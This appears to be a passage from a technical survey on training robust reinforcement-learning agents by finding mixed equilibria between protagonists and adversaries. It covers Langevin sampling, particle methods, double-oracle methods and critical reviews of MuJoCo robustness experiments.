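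### From densities to samples

To avoid storing a density, Hsieh and colleagues draw samples from it. If the protagonist starts from the uniform distribution, its density after t rounds is

pₜ₊₁(θ) ∝ exp(η[g₁(θ) + … + gₜ(θ)]).

Langevin sampling can draw from any density proportional to exp(U(θ)) by repeating the step

θ ← θ + γ∇U(θ) + √(2γ)ξ,

where γ is a small step size and ξ is fresh standard normal noise. The gradient moves θ toward higher density, and the noise keeps it from settling at a single peak. After many small steps, θ is distributed approximately according to the target density.

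This requires only the gradient of U, so the density's normalizing constant never has to be computed. The protagonist can estimate the gradient of gₜ by playing against samples from the adversary's distribution, so the samples from one round provide the gradients for the next. Hsieh and colleagues also replace each batch of samples with its mean to save memory, and Kamalaruban and colleagues applied this idea to simulated robots.

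The proven rates apply to exact densities, not to these approximations. Replacing a batch with its mean can lose all the benefit of mixing, as averaging −1 and +1 did in the interval game. Sampling also gets harder as training goes on. In the interval game, the densities after t rounds are proportional to exp(ηtθ²) and exp(−ηtω²), so their peaks sharpen with every round.

### The entropy-regularised game

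Another approach fixes the sharpness of the peaks in advance. The protagonist maximises, and the adversary minimises,

F(p, q) + S(p)/β − S(q)/β,

where the entropy S(p), the average of −ln p under p, is larger for more spread-out distributions. The number 1/β is called the temperature. At a high temperature, players have a strong incentive to spread out. At a low temperature, the game is close to the original one.

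For a fixed q, the protagonist's objective equals a constant minus 1/β times the relative entropy between p and a particular density. The protagonist's only best response is that density, and the same holds for the adversary. An equilibrium therefore satisfies the equation already given for the protagonist's density and a matching one for the adversary's:

p(θ) ∝ exp(β × average of J(θ, ω) over q),
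q(ω) ∝ exp(−β × average of J(θ, ω) over p).

If the strategy sets are compact and J is continuous, there is exactly one solution, even when the original game has many equilibria.

*On the Convergence of Min-Max Langevin Dynamics and Algorithm* (Cai, Mitra and colleagues, 2024) identifies this solution as the quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey defined for finite games in 1995. In this equilibrium, players favour better choices but never rule out worse ones. If one policy earns 0.1 more than another, its density is about 2.7 times as high at β = 10 and about 22,000 times as high at β = 100.

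In the interval game, the regularised equilibrium has densities proportional to exp(βθ²) and exp(−βω²). For large β, the protagonist's strategy guarantees a return of about 1 − 1/β, and the adversary's strategy limits the return to about 1 + 1/(2β). The duality gap in the original game is therefore about 1.5/β, or 0.03 at β = 50.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove a general bound. Let K be the range of the returns and L their Lipschitz constant. Let V be a lower bound on the volume of a ball of radius ε/(2L), as a share of each player's strategy set. The regularised equilibrium has a duality gap of at most ε in the original game if

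β ≥ (4/ε) ln[2(2K/ε − 1)(1 − V)/V].

The number of parameters affects the bound through V, which shrinks exponentially as parameters are added. Suppose every parameter lies on a circle of length 1, with K = 1, L = 2 and ε = 0.1. The bound then requires a β of about 260 with one parameter per player and about 1,600 with ten.

Such low temperatures can make Langevin sampling very slow. If moving from one good region of policies to another means passing through policies that earn 0.1 less, the crossing time grows roughly like exp(0.1β), which is about 22,000 at β = 100 and over 10⁶⁹ at β = 1,600. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues note that the convergence results available to them required a temperature at least comparable to the Lipschitz constant, which is too high for an accurate equilibrium. Some games need a much smaller β than their bound requires. In the interval game, for example, β = 15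 gives a gap of about 0.1.

### Moving and reweighting particles

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues propose a second method that needs no entropy term. Each player keeps a finite set of policies, called particles, and a weight for each one. For the protagonist, particle θᵢ with weight wᵢ follows

dθᵢ/dt = γ × gradient of θᵢ's average return,
dwᵢ/dt = αwᵢ × (θᵢ's average return − the whole mixture's average return).

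The adversary's particles follow the same updates with the opposite sign. With γ = 0, the particles stay in place and the method is mirror descent on their weights. With α = 0, the particles move but keep their weights. Using both updates lets the method shift probability from a bad policy to a better one far away without passing through the bad policies in between. The method is named after the Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are when probability can be both moved and reweighted.

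Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that, for any ε > 0, the players' time-averaged distributions reach a duality gap of at most ε at a specific time if γ/α is small enough. How small it must be depends on the number of parameters. The theorem assumes infinitely many particles with an initial density that is positive everywhere. With finitely many, the number of particles needed may grow exponentially with the number of parameters. A separate result shows that the finite system approaches the infinite one over any fixed period as particles are added, but it doesn't give a rate.

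The proof treats movement as a small disturbance of mirror descent, so it doesn't explain why moving the particles helps. In experiments, faster movement worked better than the theorem would suggest. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues tested random polynomial games on spheres for 30,000 iterations. Mirror descent with fixed particles did as well as the combined method in low dimensions but much worse in high ones, and the combined method consistently had the smallest estimated gap. The estimates are lower bounds on the true gaps, because finding the exact best response would require global optimisation.

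Averaging over time also takes memory when particles move. With 50 particles per player and 30,000 iterations, each player's exact average contains 1.5 million policies. *An Exponentially Converging Particle Method for the Mixed Nash Equilibrium* (Wang and Chizat, 2023) uses a proximal-point method to avoid averaging. Each update solves a small game whose payoff includes a penalty for moving far from the current particles and weights. In practice, two gradient steps per update approximate the solution well.

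The method provably converges exponentially to the exact equilibrium if it starts close enough. The equilibrium must also be unique and use finitely many policies. Against the opponent's equilibrium strategy, only those policies may earn the value of the game, and each must be a strict local optimum with nonzero curvature. Neural networks usually violate uniqueness, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the policy.

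### When Langevin training converges

The simplest way to look for the regularised equilibrium is Langevin descent-ascent. Each particle takes noisy gradient steps against the opponent's current population, and both populations move at the same speed. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues proved that if infinite populations converge, they converge to the regularised equilibrium, but they did not prove that the populations converge.

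Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien (2026), in *Oscillating solutions to the mean-field Langevin descent-ascent flow*, show that they may not. With the roles matched to robust training, the return in their example is

J(θ, ω) = aθω + θ²/2 − θ⁴/12 − ω²/2 + ω⁴/12,

where a controls how strongly the players interact. In the regularised equilibrium at low temperature, each player splits its probability evenly between policies near −√3 and policies near +√3. Both means are then zero, so neither player gives the other a reason to favour one side.

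Now suppose each population starts tightly bunched. At a low temperature it behaves almost like a single policy, with means m for the protagonist and n for the adversary that approximately follow

dm/dt = an + m − m³/3,
dn/dt = −am + n − n³/3.

The terms with a make the point (m, n) rotate around the origin. When the rotation is fast, the other terms change r² at an average rate of 2r² − r⁴/2, where r is the distance from the origin. This rate is positive for r below 2 and negative above 2, so the point ends up close to a circle of radius 2, where a lap takes about 2π/a. Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien prove that for large enough a and low enough temperature, populations that start tightly bunched near this cycle stay near it forever.

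Strategies in this example are unbounded, but *Local exponential stability of mean-field Langevin descent–ascent and associated particle system* (Seo, Shin and colleagues, 2026) explains how to adapt it to parameters on a circle, so compactness would not prevent the cycling. No theorem can therefore guarantee that plain Langevin descent-ascent converges from every starting point in every smooth game. The results that do prove convergence change the method, restrict the game or restrict the starting point.

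**Changes to the method.** In the cycling example, each player's mean averages to zero over a lap, so a player that responds to its opponent's average behaviour should rotate much less. *Convergence of Time-Averaged Mean Field Gradient Descent Dynamics* (Lu and Monmarché, 2025) has each player respond to a running average of its opponent's past distributions, with exponentially less weight on older ones. If the average changes slowly enough, the players converge exponentially to the regularised equilibrium from any start. This holds for every twice continuously differentiable payoff on a torus, where each parameter lies on a circle, so the game can be non-convex. An earlier method by Kim and colleagues, which weighted the past differently, had only a polynomial convergence rate.

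Lu and Monmarché also reach an equilibrium of the original game by lowering the temperature during training. The temperature must fall slowly, in proportion to 1/ln t, so halving it requires squaring the elapsed time, for example from 10⁴ to 10⁸ time units.

Another change is to let one player learn much faster than the other. In the limiting case, the fast player is always at its regularised best response and the slow player faces an ordinary optimisation problem. *Convergence of two-timescale gradient descent ascent dynamics* (An and Lu, 2025) reports that earlier work proved convergence on compact sets, first in this limit and then for large but finite differences in speed. These results cover non-convex games, but a large difference in speed can make training very slow. If one player moves 1,000 times as fast as the other, a standard simulation needs steps about 1,000 times as small to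 keep the fast player stable.

**Restrictions on the game.** An and Lu allow more moderate differences in speed and unbounded parameters. They require the payoff to be strongly convex in the minimising player's parameters and strongly concave in the maximising player's outside a limited region. Convergence still depends on the speed ratio, the shape of the payoff and the temperature. A condition on distant policies is not enough by itself. In the cycling example, fourth-power terms also pull both players back from far away, yet they still cycle.

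Cai and colleagues prove exponential convergence for plain Langevin descent-ascent when the payoff is strongly convex-concave everywhere. They also give explicit bounds on the errors introduced by using finitely many particles and discrete steps. But such games always have an equilibrium between single policies, so the result does not cover the games where robust training needs mixtures.

Seo and colleagues prove that, for any twice continuously differentiable payoff on a torus, populations converge exponentially to the regularised equilibrium if they start close enough to it. They measure closeness by Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other, so the theorem can also apply to finite sets of particles. With N particles, the populations approach the equilibrium to within an error that shrinks as a power of N, and stay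 near it for a time exponential in N. Earlier estimates of the particle error were informative only up to times of order ln N.

In *Local convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics*, Wang and Chizat (2026) also independently prove exponential convergence near the equilibrium and give an explicit rate. They measure distance by chi-squared divergence, the average squared relative error in the density, which is infinite for a finite set of particles. The guaranteed rate is 2/β times the smaller Poincaré constant of the two equilibrium densities. A Poincaré constant is small when a density has separate peaks and random motion seldom crosses between them. In the cycling example, the valley between the two peaks has a depth of 0.75, so the constant falls roughly like exp(−0.75β), which is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ at β = 20. Local convergence may therefore be too slow to be useful at the temperatures needed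 for accuracy.

If parameters are unbounded and the equilibrium density has heavy tails, the Poincaré constant can be zero. An and Wang prove that the players still converge from a nearby start, but only at a polynomial rate. If the density falls off like a power of the distance and the starting error has a bounded sixth moment, the chi-squared divergence shrinks at least as fast as t⁻². For any length of time, some allowed starting point places a small disturbance far enough out in the tail that it lasts that long, so no exponential rate holds for all allowed starting points.

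The table compares these results for the regularised game with infinitely many particles.

| Method | Games covered | Starting point | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-averaged gradients (Lu and Monmarché) | General non-convex, on a torus | Any | Exponential |
| One player much faster (earlier work described by An and Lu) | General non-convex, on compact sets | Any | Proved for large differences in speed |
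| Moderate differences in speed (An and Lu) | Convex-concave outside a limited region, with further conditions | Any | Exponential |
| Plain Langevin (Cai and colleagues) | Strongly convex-concave | Any | Exponential |
| Plain Langevin (Seo and colleagues) | General non-convex, on a torus | Near equilibrium | Exponential |
| Plain Langevin (Wang and Chizat) | Non-convex, with positive Poincaré constants | Near equilibrium | Exponential, with an explicit rate |
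| Plain Langevin (An and Wang) | Non-convex, unbounded, with heavy tails | Near equilibrium | Polynomial |

### Adding one best response at a time

The double-oracle method avoids distributions over the whole parameter space. Each player starts with a small set of policies, and a linear program finds the equilibrium of the matrix game between the two sets. Each player then searches all its policies for a best response to the opponent's strategy in that equilibrium and adds it to its set. The method stops when neither best response improves on the current value. In a finite game it must reach an equilibrium, because every round before the last adds at least one new policy.

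Suppose both players start with only the policy 1 in the interval game. The protagonist adds −1 to get away from the adversary, and the adversary then adds −1 to follow. In the equilibrium of the resulting two-by-two game, each player plays 1 and −1 with equal probability. The adversary's best response to this mixture is 0, which it adds next. In the new restricted equilibrium, the protagonist keeps the same mixture and the adversary plays 0. This is also an equilibrium of the full game.

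In continuous games, the method provably brings the duality gap down to any ε > 0 in finitely many rounds if both sets are compact and J is Lipschitz with constant L. While the gap exceeds ε, at least one player's best response improves on the current value v by more than ε/2. Suppose the protagonist's response θ does. The protagonist's older policies earn at most v against the same adversary mixture, because that mixture is part of the restricted equilibrium. Since returns change by at most L per unit of distance, θ must be more than ε/(2L) away from every older policy. The same reasoning applies to the adversary. A compact set has room for only finitely many policies that far apart, so the gap eventually falls to ε or below.

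This argument also limits the number of rounds, but very loosely. For ε = 0.1 in the interval game, each player can have at most 160 such policies. With ten parameters and the same L, the limit is about 10²².

The proof also assumes exact best responses. Policy-space response oracles, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, use deep reinforcement learning to train approximate best responses. If training misses a better response, the measured gap is too small and the method may stop too early.

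Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, study how many policies these methods may need. Most versions choose the mixture to respond to using only the payoffs between policies they already have. For any such rule and any N, there is a symmetric game with N strategies in which the method either never finds an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first, even with exact best responses.

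The equilibrium in these games may be simple. For any odd number S up to N, Zhang, Yang and colleagues construct a bad case with an equilibrium that uses only S strategies. A different rule, designed for that game, reaches an equilibrium in at most S + 2 rounds. With N = 100 and S = 3, that is 5 rounds instead of at least 99. The faster rule needs payoffs from the full game, which a designer would not normally have. The sampling bound is consistent with this result because it guarantees that a small approximate mixture exists but does not provide a way to find it.

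Their practical method tries to choose more carefully which policies to add. In each round, it trains candidate policies against several different mixtures. It then estimates how exploitable the best mixture would be after adding each candidate, and keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate. It also adds the opposing policy that it trained to make this estimate. Each round takes more training, but the method reached lower exploitability than earlier versions with the same number of interactions with the game.

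Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized Policy Gradient with Learned Mixtures of Gaussians for Games*, train a single network instead of a growing set of networks. At each decision, the network outputs the means, spreads and weights of several normal distributions over actions. This is a stochastic policy rather than a mixture of policies. In a one-move game, two narrow normal distributions could still approximate playing −1 or +1 with equal probability, which a single normal distribution cannot.

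Ordinary gradient training may cycle in these games, so Kubíček and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy and periodically replace the reference with the current policy. They prove that with a strong enough penalty, training converges to a unique solution for each fixed reference. In convex-concave games, repeatedly replacing the reference leads to a duality gap of at most (M₁ + M₂)σ²/2, where M₁ and M₂ bound the payoff's second derivatives in each player's action and σ is the smallest allowed spread. If both bounds are 2 and σ = 0.1, the gap is at most 0.02. However, both theorems cover only a single normal distribution per player, so they don't apply to the mixtures the method was designed to learn.

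In sequential games, the method matched or beat the final strategies of policy-space response oracles with 3.5 to 5.5 times fewer samples. After training on a single graphics processor, it played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em about as well as Slumbot, an improved version of the program that won the 2018 computer poker competition. Policy-space response oracles came closer to equilibrium than the method did in the Glicksberg–Gross game, a one-move game whose equilibrium requires infinitely many actions. They can keep adding distributions to the mixture, while the method's network has a fixed number.

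## Whether mixed-equilibrium training has produced more robust agents

Kamalaruban and colleagues first tried to train robust agents by searching for a mixed equilibrium. On simulated robots, their method generally did better than ordinary adversarial training. But the agents they tested were single deterministic policies, and a version of the method with no adversary did about as well. Later studies trained one policy against several adversaries, or built actual mixtures. Some report large gains, but their comparisons don't show how much of the gain comes from mixing.

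### From a distribution to one network

The method, MixedNE-LD, is a simplified form of the Langevin sampling that Hsieh and colleagues proposed. Each round t starts with one protagonist θₜ and one adversary ωₜ.

1. Hold the adversary at ωₜ and take Kₜ noisy gradient steps from θₜ. Each step is θ ← θ + η∇J(θ, ωₜ) + √(2η)σₜξ, where η is the step size, ξ is fresh standard normal noise and σₜ sets the strength of the noise.
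2. Do the same for the adversary, with the protagonist held at θₜ and the sign of the gradient reversed.
3. Keep a running average of each player's samples. In the robot experiments, each new sample gets a weight of 0.9 and the previous average a weight of 0.1.
4. Move θₜ and ωₜ nine-tenths of the way to their averages. These are the policies for the next round.

The output is the last pair of policies. The designer deploys the single network θ and never draws from a mixture.

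With constant noise and enough small steps, step 1 would sample from a density proportional to exp(J(θ, ωₜ)/σₜ²). The settings in the robot experiments are far from these conditions. The noise starts at 0.01 or less and halves about every 14,000 rounds. The number of steps Kₜ starts at 1, reaches 2 after about 69,000 rounds and peaks at 15 after about 271,000. By then the noise is about a millionth of its starting strength, so the algorithm never averages many widely spread samples. While Kₜ is 1, a whole round amounts to 81% of one noisy gradient step.

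Even the ideal density would be concentrated close to a single point. At σ = 0.01, a policy whose return is 0.001 lower than another's has a density about 22,000 times lower.

Glicksberg's theorem guarantees an equilibrium between distributions over policies, but a single network may not match the worst-case performance of that equilibrium. Tessler and colleagues give a one-state example in which it cannot. Kamalaruban and colleagues claim only that sampling makes training steadier, and a test of single policies can support that claim.

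### Eight robots with the wrong mass

The experiments used eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The adversary's action made up a share δ = 0.1 of the combined action, and the protagonist's made up the rest. Each agent trained for 500,000 simulated steps with the standard mass and friction, and each result is an average over five training runs with different random seeds. In testing, Kamalaruban and colleagues removed the adversary and varied either the robot's mass, from half to double the standard value, or its friction.

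The learning algorithm was DDPG, in which one network estimates the return of each action and another learns to choose actions with high estimates. The baselines were gradient ascent-descent, which Tessler and colleagues had used, and Extra-Adam, in which each player takes a trial step before the real one.

| Task | Approximate range of plotted rewards, all methods, changed mass | Initial Langevin noise chosen for MixedNE-LD |
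|---|---|---|
| Walker | 300 to 900 | 10⁻² |
| Half-Cheetah | −400 to 1,000 | 10⁻² |
| Hopper | 400 to 900 | 10⁻³ |
| Ant | 0 to 600 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Swimmer | 15 to 50 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Reacher | −11 to −7 | 10⁻³ |
| Humanoid | 100 to 500 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Inverted pendulum | 500 to 1,000 | 10⁻³ |

Kamalaruban and colleagues report that MixedNE-LD was more robust than both baselines. They single out the inverted pendulum, where the method of Tessler and colleagues had failed. They present the results as curves and give no average gain for each task. One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper thought that MixedNE-LD looked worse in some experiments and asked why. On Swimmer, tuning selected the weakest noise available, so sampling probably contributed little to any gain there.

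The comparison also favours MixedNE-LD in two ways. The tuning tried 24 combinations of settings per task for MixedNE-LD and six for each baseline, and a wider search is more likely to find a lucky result. MixedNE-LD also makes up to 15 network updates per round, compared with one for gradient ascent-descent. If each simulated step triggers one round, MixedNE-LD makes about 4.7 million updates in total and gradient ascent-descent makes 0.5 million.

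The DDPG agents were weak. When Kamalaruban and colleagues switched to TD3, a refinement of DDPG that takes the lower of two estimates of the return, the plotted rewards on Ant rose from at most about 600 to between 2,000 and 6,000. A reviewer argued that the TD3 results mattered more than the DDPG results and that MixedNE-LD's advantage seemed smaller with TD3. The published paper shows TD3 results for four tasks. With TD3, MixedNE-LD also beat soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm without an adversary, on every task except Walker.

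Two reviewers asked for a comparison with the method of Pinto and colleagues, which applies forces to the robot's body. Another objection was that the tests should include changes that no disturbance of the actions could imitate. Kamalaruban and colleagues acknowledge that their adversary does not cover such changes.

None of these tests measures exploitability. Changing the mass shows how a policy copes with particular changes, but a newly trained adversary might find something much worse.

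### The same noise without an adversary

Kamalaruban and colleagues also ran their method with δ = 0 and a single Langevin step per round. With these settings, the method is ordinary DDPG with noise added to the policy network's updates. It takes no more computation than the baselines, so extra updates can't explain its results. In their experiments, this version did about as well as the two-player version, and they recommend it in practice.

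Without an adversary there is no game and therefore no mixed equilibrium, so the result suggests that much of the benefit comes from the noise.

Noise may help because it favours policies whose neighbours also do well. Suppose one group of policies scores 1 but occupies an interval of width 0.01, and another scores 0.9 over an interval of width 1. At a temperature σ² of 0.1, a Langevin sampler spends about 97% of its time in the wider group. Small errors in the policy do less harm there, and small changes in the robot may too. But at σ = 0.01 the temperature is 0.0001, and in the long run the sampler would nearly always be in the narrow group. The noise may instead help by making the agent explore more early in training.

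A designer could test mixing itself by keeping many Langevin samples and drawing one before each episode. If this mixture performed better than the averaged network against newly trained adversaries, the advantage would come from mixing.

### Checking the toy game

The theoretical argument for MixedNE-LD uses the game with return θ²ω² − θω, where gradient play that starts with θω above ½ settles on a curve of false solutions, θω = ½. Kamalaruban and colleagues add that it otherwise converges to the equilibrium at (0, 0), but their own calculation rules that out. The players follow

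dθ/dt = 2θω² − ω and dω/dt = θ − 2θ²ω.

Multiplying the first equation by θ and the second by ω, then adding them, gives zero, so θ² + ω² never changes. Gradient play therefore stays at its initial distance r from (0, 0) and can't converge to that point unless it starts there.

The direction φ of the point (θ, ω), measured as an angle around the origin, changes at the rate 1 − r² sin 2φ, where r is the point's distance from the origin. If r is below 1, this rate is always positive and the players circle the origin forever. If r is above 1 but small enough that the players stay within their limits of −2 and 2, almost every starting point leads to the false solutions, including points with θω below ½, such as θ = 1.5 and ω = 0.

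With the step size of 0.1 that Kamalaruban and colleagues use, each extra-gradient step near the equilibrium shrinks the distance to it by about 0.5%. This effect disappears in the continuous limit.

For MixedNE-LD, they calculate what happens in two noisy steps from a point on the curve. The expected value of θω falls by

4η²[η(θ² + ω²) + 14η²].

At θ = ω = √½, where θ² + ω² = 1, a step size of 0.1 gives a fall of 0.0096, from 0.5 to 0.4904. This assumes noise of strength 1, but their toy experiments use 0.01. The same two-step calculation then gives a fall of only 4 × 10⁻⁷. (The experiments also take 50 noisy steps per round and average them, so the calculation doesn't describe them exactly.)

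A smaller product doesn't mean a smaller distance from the equilibrium, although Kamalaruban and colleagues describe the fall as a move toward it. With noise of strength 1, each step adds 0.4 to the expected value of θ² + ω², the squared distance from the equilibrium. After two steps, this expected value has grown from 1 to more than 1.8. Noise moves the players off the curve, but the theorem doesn't show that it brings them to (0, 0).

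They also give (0, 0) as the only mixed equilibrium, but the protagonist's optimal distributions are exactly those with mean 0. With any other mean, a small ω of the same sign as the mean makes the expected return negative. Replacing an optimal distribution with its average gives θ = 0, which is also optimal, so this game can't be used to show the harm that averaging does in the interval game.

### Several adversaries for one protagonist

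A policy that trains against one adversary may learn to counter only that adversary. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot that walks east while an adversary blows wind from the north or south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall when the wind stops. Drawing each gust independently from a distribution centered on zero helps little, because the gusts cancel out and the robot never meets a strong, steady wind.

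They therefore trained one protagonist against a population of adversaries, drawing one at random for each episode. The adversaries started from different random weights, and nothing else in the training pushed them to differ. An adversary could add up to 0.25 to each component of the action, while the protagonist's own components ranged from −1 to 1. The total number of simulated steps was the same for every population size, so with five adversaries, each got about a fifth of the experience that a single adversary would.

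The table shows average rewards over ten seeds on eight test settings with altered friction, which Vinitsky and colleagues had not used for tuning.

| Training | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Random mass and friction | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

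Vinitsky and colleagues found that training against three adversaries beat training against one by 75% on Hopper, and that training against five beat training against one by 13% on Half-Cheetah. On Ant, the best population gained only 2%, and five adversaries did no better than one. They tried up to eleven adversaries on Hopper, but test rewards stopped improving after three.

The last row shows domain randomisation, in which the designer varies the simulator's mass and friction according to a fixed distribution. It did best on Hopper and Ant but worst on Half-Cheetah, where the agent learned to do well at low friction and did less well at higher friction. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomisation became the most robust method on Half-Cheetah too. So adversary populations didn't beat well-chosen random variation, but with them the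 designer needed to know less about which variation to choose.

Vinitsky and colleagues also tested each agent against adversaries from other training runs. Agents trained with one adversary did well against their own but very badly against the others, while agents trained with three did about equally well against all of them. This is evidence about exploitability, but the adversaries from other runs had not trained against the agent being tested, and adversaries trained as part of a population might be weaker attackers.

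Only the adversary uses a mixture here, and the designer deploys one stochastic policy. A mixed adversary can still be useful, because even the best single policy may need to train against several adversaries. Vinitsky and colleagues leave open whether their populations approximate a mixed equilibrium or just make it more likely that one adversary is strong. They suggest giving a single adversary random input so that it can behave like a mixture. If a single adversary given one random number per episode matched the population's results, the benefit would come from mixing rather than from having several networks.

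### A mixture trained against persistent disturbances

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, trained a mixture for the protagonist as well. They limited how fast a disturbance could change, because in reality a strong wind rarely reverses direction from one moment to the next. Each disturbance had a size of at most ε, and in most of their experiments it could change by at most ε/5 per step, so going from full strength in one direction to full strength in the opposite direction took at least ten steps.

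GRAD is a version of policy-space response oracles. It trains each new protagonist against adversaries drawn from their current equilibrium mixture, and each new adversary against protagonists drawn from theirs. It outputs the final pair of mixtures. The convergence result covers a fixed number of steps and finitely many actions, whereas the robots in the experiments have continuous actions.

Liang and colleagues tested GRAD on Hopper, Walker, Half-Cheetah, Ant and Humanoid. They trained new attackers from scratch against each finished agent and reported its reward under the strongest attack. This tests exploitability much better than changing the robot's mass does. Against slowly changing attacks on the agent's observations, GRAD's average reward was 45% higher than the best baseline's. Against attacks on its actions in Humanoid, the advantage was 17% when the disturbance could change freely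 and 40% when it had to change slowly. Against slowly changing attacks on both observations and actions, GRAD led by at least 10% on every task.

Some of these gains may come from training against the right kind of attack. GRAD trained with slowly changing disturbances, as did one baseline in the tests with attacks on observations and the main baseline in the tests with attacks on both observations and actions. The baselines in the tests with attacks on actions alone were existing methods designed for other disturbances, so the 40% figure reflects both the training method and the choice of attacks.

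Liang and colleagues trained each method with ten seeds and reported the run with median robustness. This avoids picking the luckiest run, but the spread they report is over 100 episodes of one agent, so it doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs.

One of their results also shows that a trained attacker may be far from the worst case. Against agents trained with an earlier method, WocaR, an attacker whose disturbance could change by at most 0.02 per step did the most damage. Attackers with looser limits did less damage, although they could have used the same attack. The reward under a trained attack is thus an upper estimate of the agent's worst-case reward, which may be much lower.

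GRAD is mainly compared with agents from other methods, which differ from it in many ways besides mixing. To isolate the effect of mixing, one would train new attackers against the whole mixture, without revealing which policy was drawn, and against each policy in it separately. One could also compare GRAD with a single policy trained against GRAD's final adversary mixture for the same total amount of training. If that policy did as well, the benefit would come from training against varied adversaries rather than from mixing.

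### Adversaries that start weak

Other recent methods try to make adversarial training more stable without building a mixture of policies. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) presents QARL, which adds an entropy bonus, multiplied by a temperature, to the adversary's objective. Training starts at a very high temperature, where the adversary acts at random, so the protagonist can learn the basic task. As the temperature falls toward zero, the adversary increasingly picks the most harmful actions. The randomness is in individual actions, and the designer deploys one policy.

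*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* introduces RACER, which builds on QARL. RACER penalizes the adversary when the protagonist is already close to falling, because a robot that keeps falling learns little. With this penalty, the game is no longer zero-sum. RACER also discourages large differences between the outputs of the two networks that estimate returns.

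The RACER study compares these methods with MixedNE-LD, Pinto and colleagues' RARL, and CAT, which strengthens the adversary on a fixed schedule. After training, the researchers froze each protagonist and trained an adversary against it. The table gives average returns and standard deviations over five seeds.

| Method | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
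| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 498 ± 1 |
| MixedNE-LD | 233 ± 42 | 135 ± 215 | 227 ± 54 | 238 ± 180 |
| CAT | 229 ± 24 | 144 ± 71 | 193 ± 14 | 301 ± 21 |
| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498 ± 1 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 499 ± 0.3 |

In the comparison that two NeurIPS reviewers had asked for, MixedNE-LD has a lower average than RARL on all four tasks. But the difference is large compared with the variation between seeds only on Cartpole-Balance, where it is about three standard errors. On the other tasks it is at most 1.2 standard errors.

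The two methods also faced different adversaries. MixedNE-LD's adversary acted through the same controls as the protagonist, while RARL's pushed on the robot's body. The retest used the same noise setting for every task, whereas Kamalaruban and colleagues had tuned it for each one.

In a separate test on Cheetah-Run, adding RACER's two changes improved both RARL and MixedNE-LD. Better training can evidently make an agent more robust without any mixture. One could test whether mixing adds anything by saving several RACER policies from the same run, finding the best probabilities for drawing among them, and comparing that mixture with the best single policy against new attackers.

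*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz et al., 2026) also reports a benefit from limiting how sharply players optimise. Its agents avoid risk and favour better actions without always choosing the best one. They did substantially better with partners they had not trained with than agents trained toward a Nash equilibrium did. However, the tasks were coordination tasks, where two agents can fail because each has learned a different equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, exact equilibrium strategies from different runs still guarantee the value of the game, so the result is only indirect evidence about robust training.

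### How to isolate the effect of mixing

In small games, researchers can measure how far a mixture is from equilibrium, and Kubíček and colleagues use one such measure, the duality gap, to compare their method with others. They note that earlier methods that keep several weighted choices, such as that of Hsieh and colleagues, had not been extended to sequential games. MixedNE-LD handles sequential tasks, but only by reducing each player's distribution to one network.

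For a robot, nobody can compute an attacker's exact best response, but a designer who has trained a mixture of policies can still test directly whether mixing helps. The designer draws a policy from the mixture before every episode, hides the draw, and trains an attacker to minimise the average return. This attacker needs memory because it may be able to recognise the policy from the robot's first few moves. The designer then trains a separate attacker against each policy in the mixture. The gain from mixing is the return under the first attacker minus the highest return that any single policy achieves under its own attacker. All the attackers should get the same amount of training, since a mixture can look robust merely because it is harder to learn to attack.

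The same experiment could include one network that imitates a mixture by using a random number drawn at the start of each episode, and another that randomises only its individual actions. If both did as well as the mixture itself, the designer could deploy the simplest of the three.

Such a test would need more training runs than the five or ten used in the studies above. On Walker-Run, RARL's returns had a standard deviation of about 50 around an average of 258. With that much variation, a study would need about 58 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference between two separately trained methods at the 5% significance level. Comparing a mixture with its own members should take fewer runs, because they come from the same run and differences between runs affect both.
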